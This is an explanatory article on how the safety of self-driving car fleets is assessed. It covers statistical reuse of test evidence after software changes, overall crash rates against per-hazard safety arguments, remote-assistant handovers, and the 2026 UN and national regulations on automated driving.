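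In one example, a car moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. An assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios. Beforehand, the assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the method supports 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%.

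Those 1,000 old scenarios provide only about as much evidence as 120 new ones. Collecting more old scenarios soon stops helping, because the result depends on how sure the assessor is that the change did no harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies similar mathematics to a new version of a car's software, where the assessor must judge how likely the new version is to be no worse than the old one.

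That judgement can be right overall but wrong about one hazard. For example, the many miles Waymo had already driven did not reveal that its August 2025 release would drive past stopped school buses.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that a new component with the same interface may need only local checks, while a change in what components pass to each other can invalidate several later claims in the safety case. Even adding a sign class to a classifier would require the developer to recalibrate its confidence and refit the out-of-distribution detector. The human error rate could also shift, because people would receive a different mix of signs.

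### One crash rate or an argument for each hazard

Some people would judge a fleet mainly by whether it crashes less than human drivers do. In 2017, a German ethics committee quoted by Gottschalk and colleagues took the similar view that approval is justifiable only if automated driving promises at least to reduce harm compared with human driving.

A crash rate has the advantage of including hazards nobody listed, mistakes by remote assistants and failures with shared causes, all of which a calculation like the one for the unseen sign can miss. It also measures what people care about most. If Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes is even roughly right, keeping the cars off the road until developers have a complete safety argument for every hazard would lead to many avoidable injuries.

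A large fleet can measure its injury rate much sooner than its death rate. Injuries are roughly a hundred times as common as deaths, so Waymo's 4 million miles a week can produce useful injury figures within months. To show with 95% confidence that it matches the German death rate for human drivers, the fleet would need more than two years without a death, and its software would change many times in that period. The human figures used for comparison should also come from similar roads and count the same kinds of crash.

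The case for separate arguments is that an overall rate can hide a serious danger to a small group. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of which injures a road worker, while a robotaxi fleet has five over the same distance, three of which injure road workers. The fleet would have 95% fewer serious crashes but be three times as dangerous to road workers. Waymo's figure and Koopman's rough estimate that its cars were ten times worse than people at school-bus violations could therefore both be correct.

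The overall crash rate is also weak evidence about handovers, because most miles don't involve one. A developer can get better evidence by counting how often handovers occur and recording how the car responds. This produces useful data long before there are enough crashes to count.

A low crash rate is a strong reason to let a fleet operate, but it can't justify letting the cars keep driving in situations where they repeatedly make the same dangerous mistake. California's restriction on Waymo follows this logic, since it covers only freeways. Developers can't realistically provide full statistical proof of safety for every hazard. Herd and colleagues note that current safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest.

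### The law in late 2026

The UN rules from June 2026 use the safety-case approach. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes two regulations. One is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. Countries still have to bring it into their own law. Connected Automated Driving expected the rules to enter into force in late July, and lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among their supporters.

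Under that regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it, a manufacturer must:

- run a safety management system
- test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- provide a safety case for the whole driving task
- monitor the vehicles after launch and report problems.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules depend more on these duties than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, makes a similar point. This approach suits handovers, since no track test can show how remote assistants perform on a busy night. It also makes the outcome depend on the reviewer's skill, and two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents a shared validation method as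 a way to avoid fragmented national approaches. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 has set the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It allows a "remote intervention operator" to help a vehicle but not to drive it. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also provides for licensing the companies that operate vehicles with nobody in charge on board. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

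The United States doesn't require federal approval of an ADS before sale. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards, and states can restrict where driverless cars operate. Senator Markey's office (2026) found in March that companies were setting their own limits on the delay between car and remote assistant. Markey urged NHTSA to investigate and announced a bill that would set standards for delay, reporting, and assistants' location and qualifications. If the reporting rules covered how often assistants help and how often their answers are wrong, outsiders could check the part of a company's safety case that relies on them.
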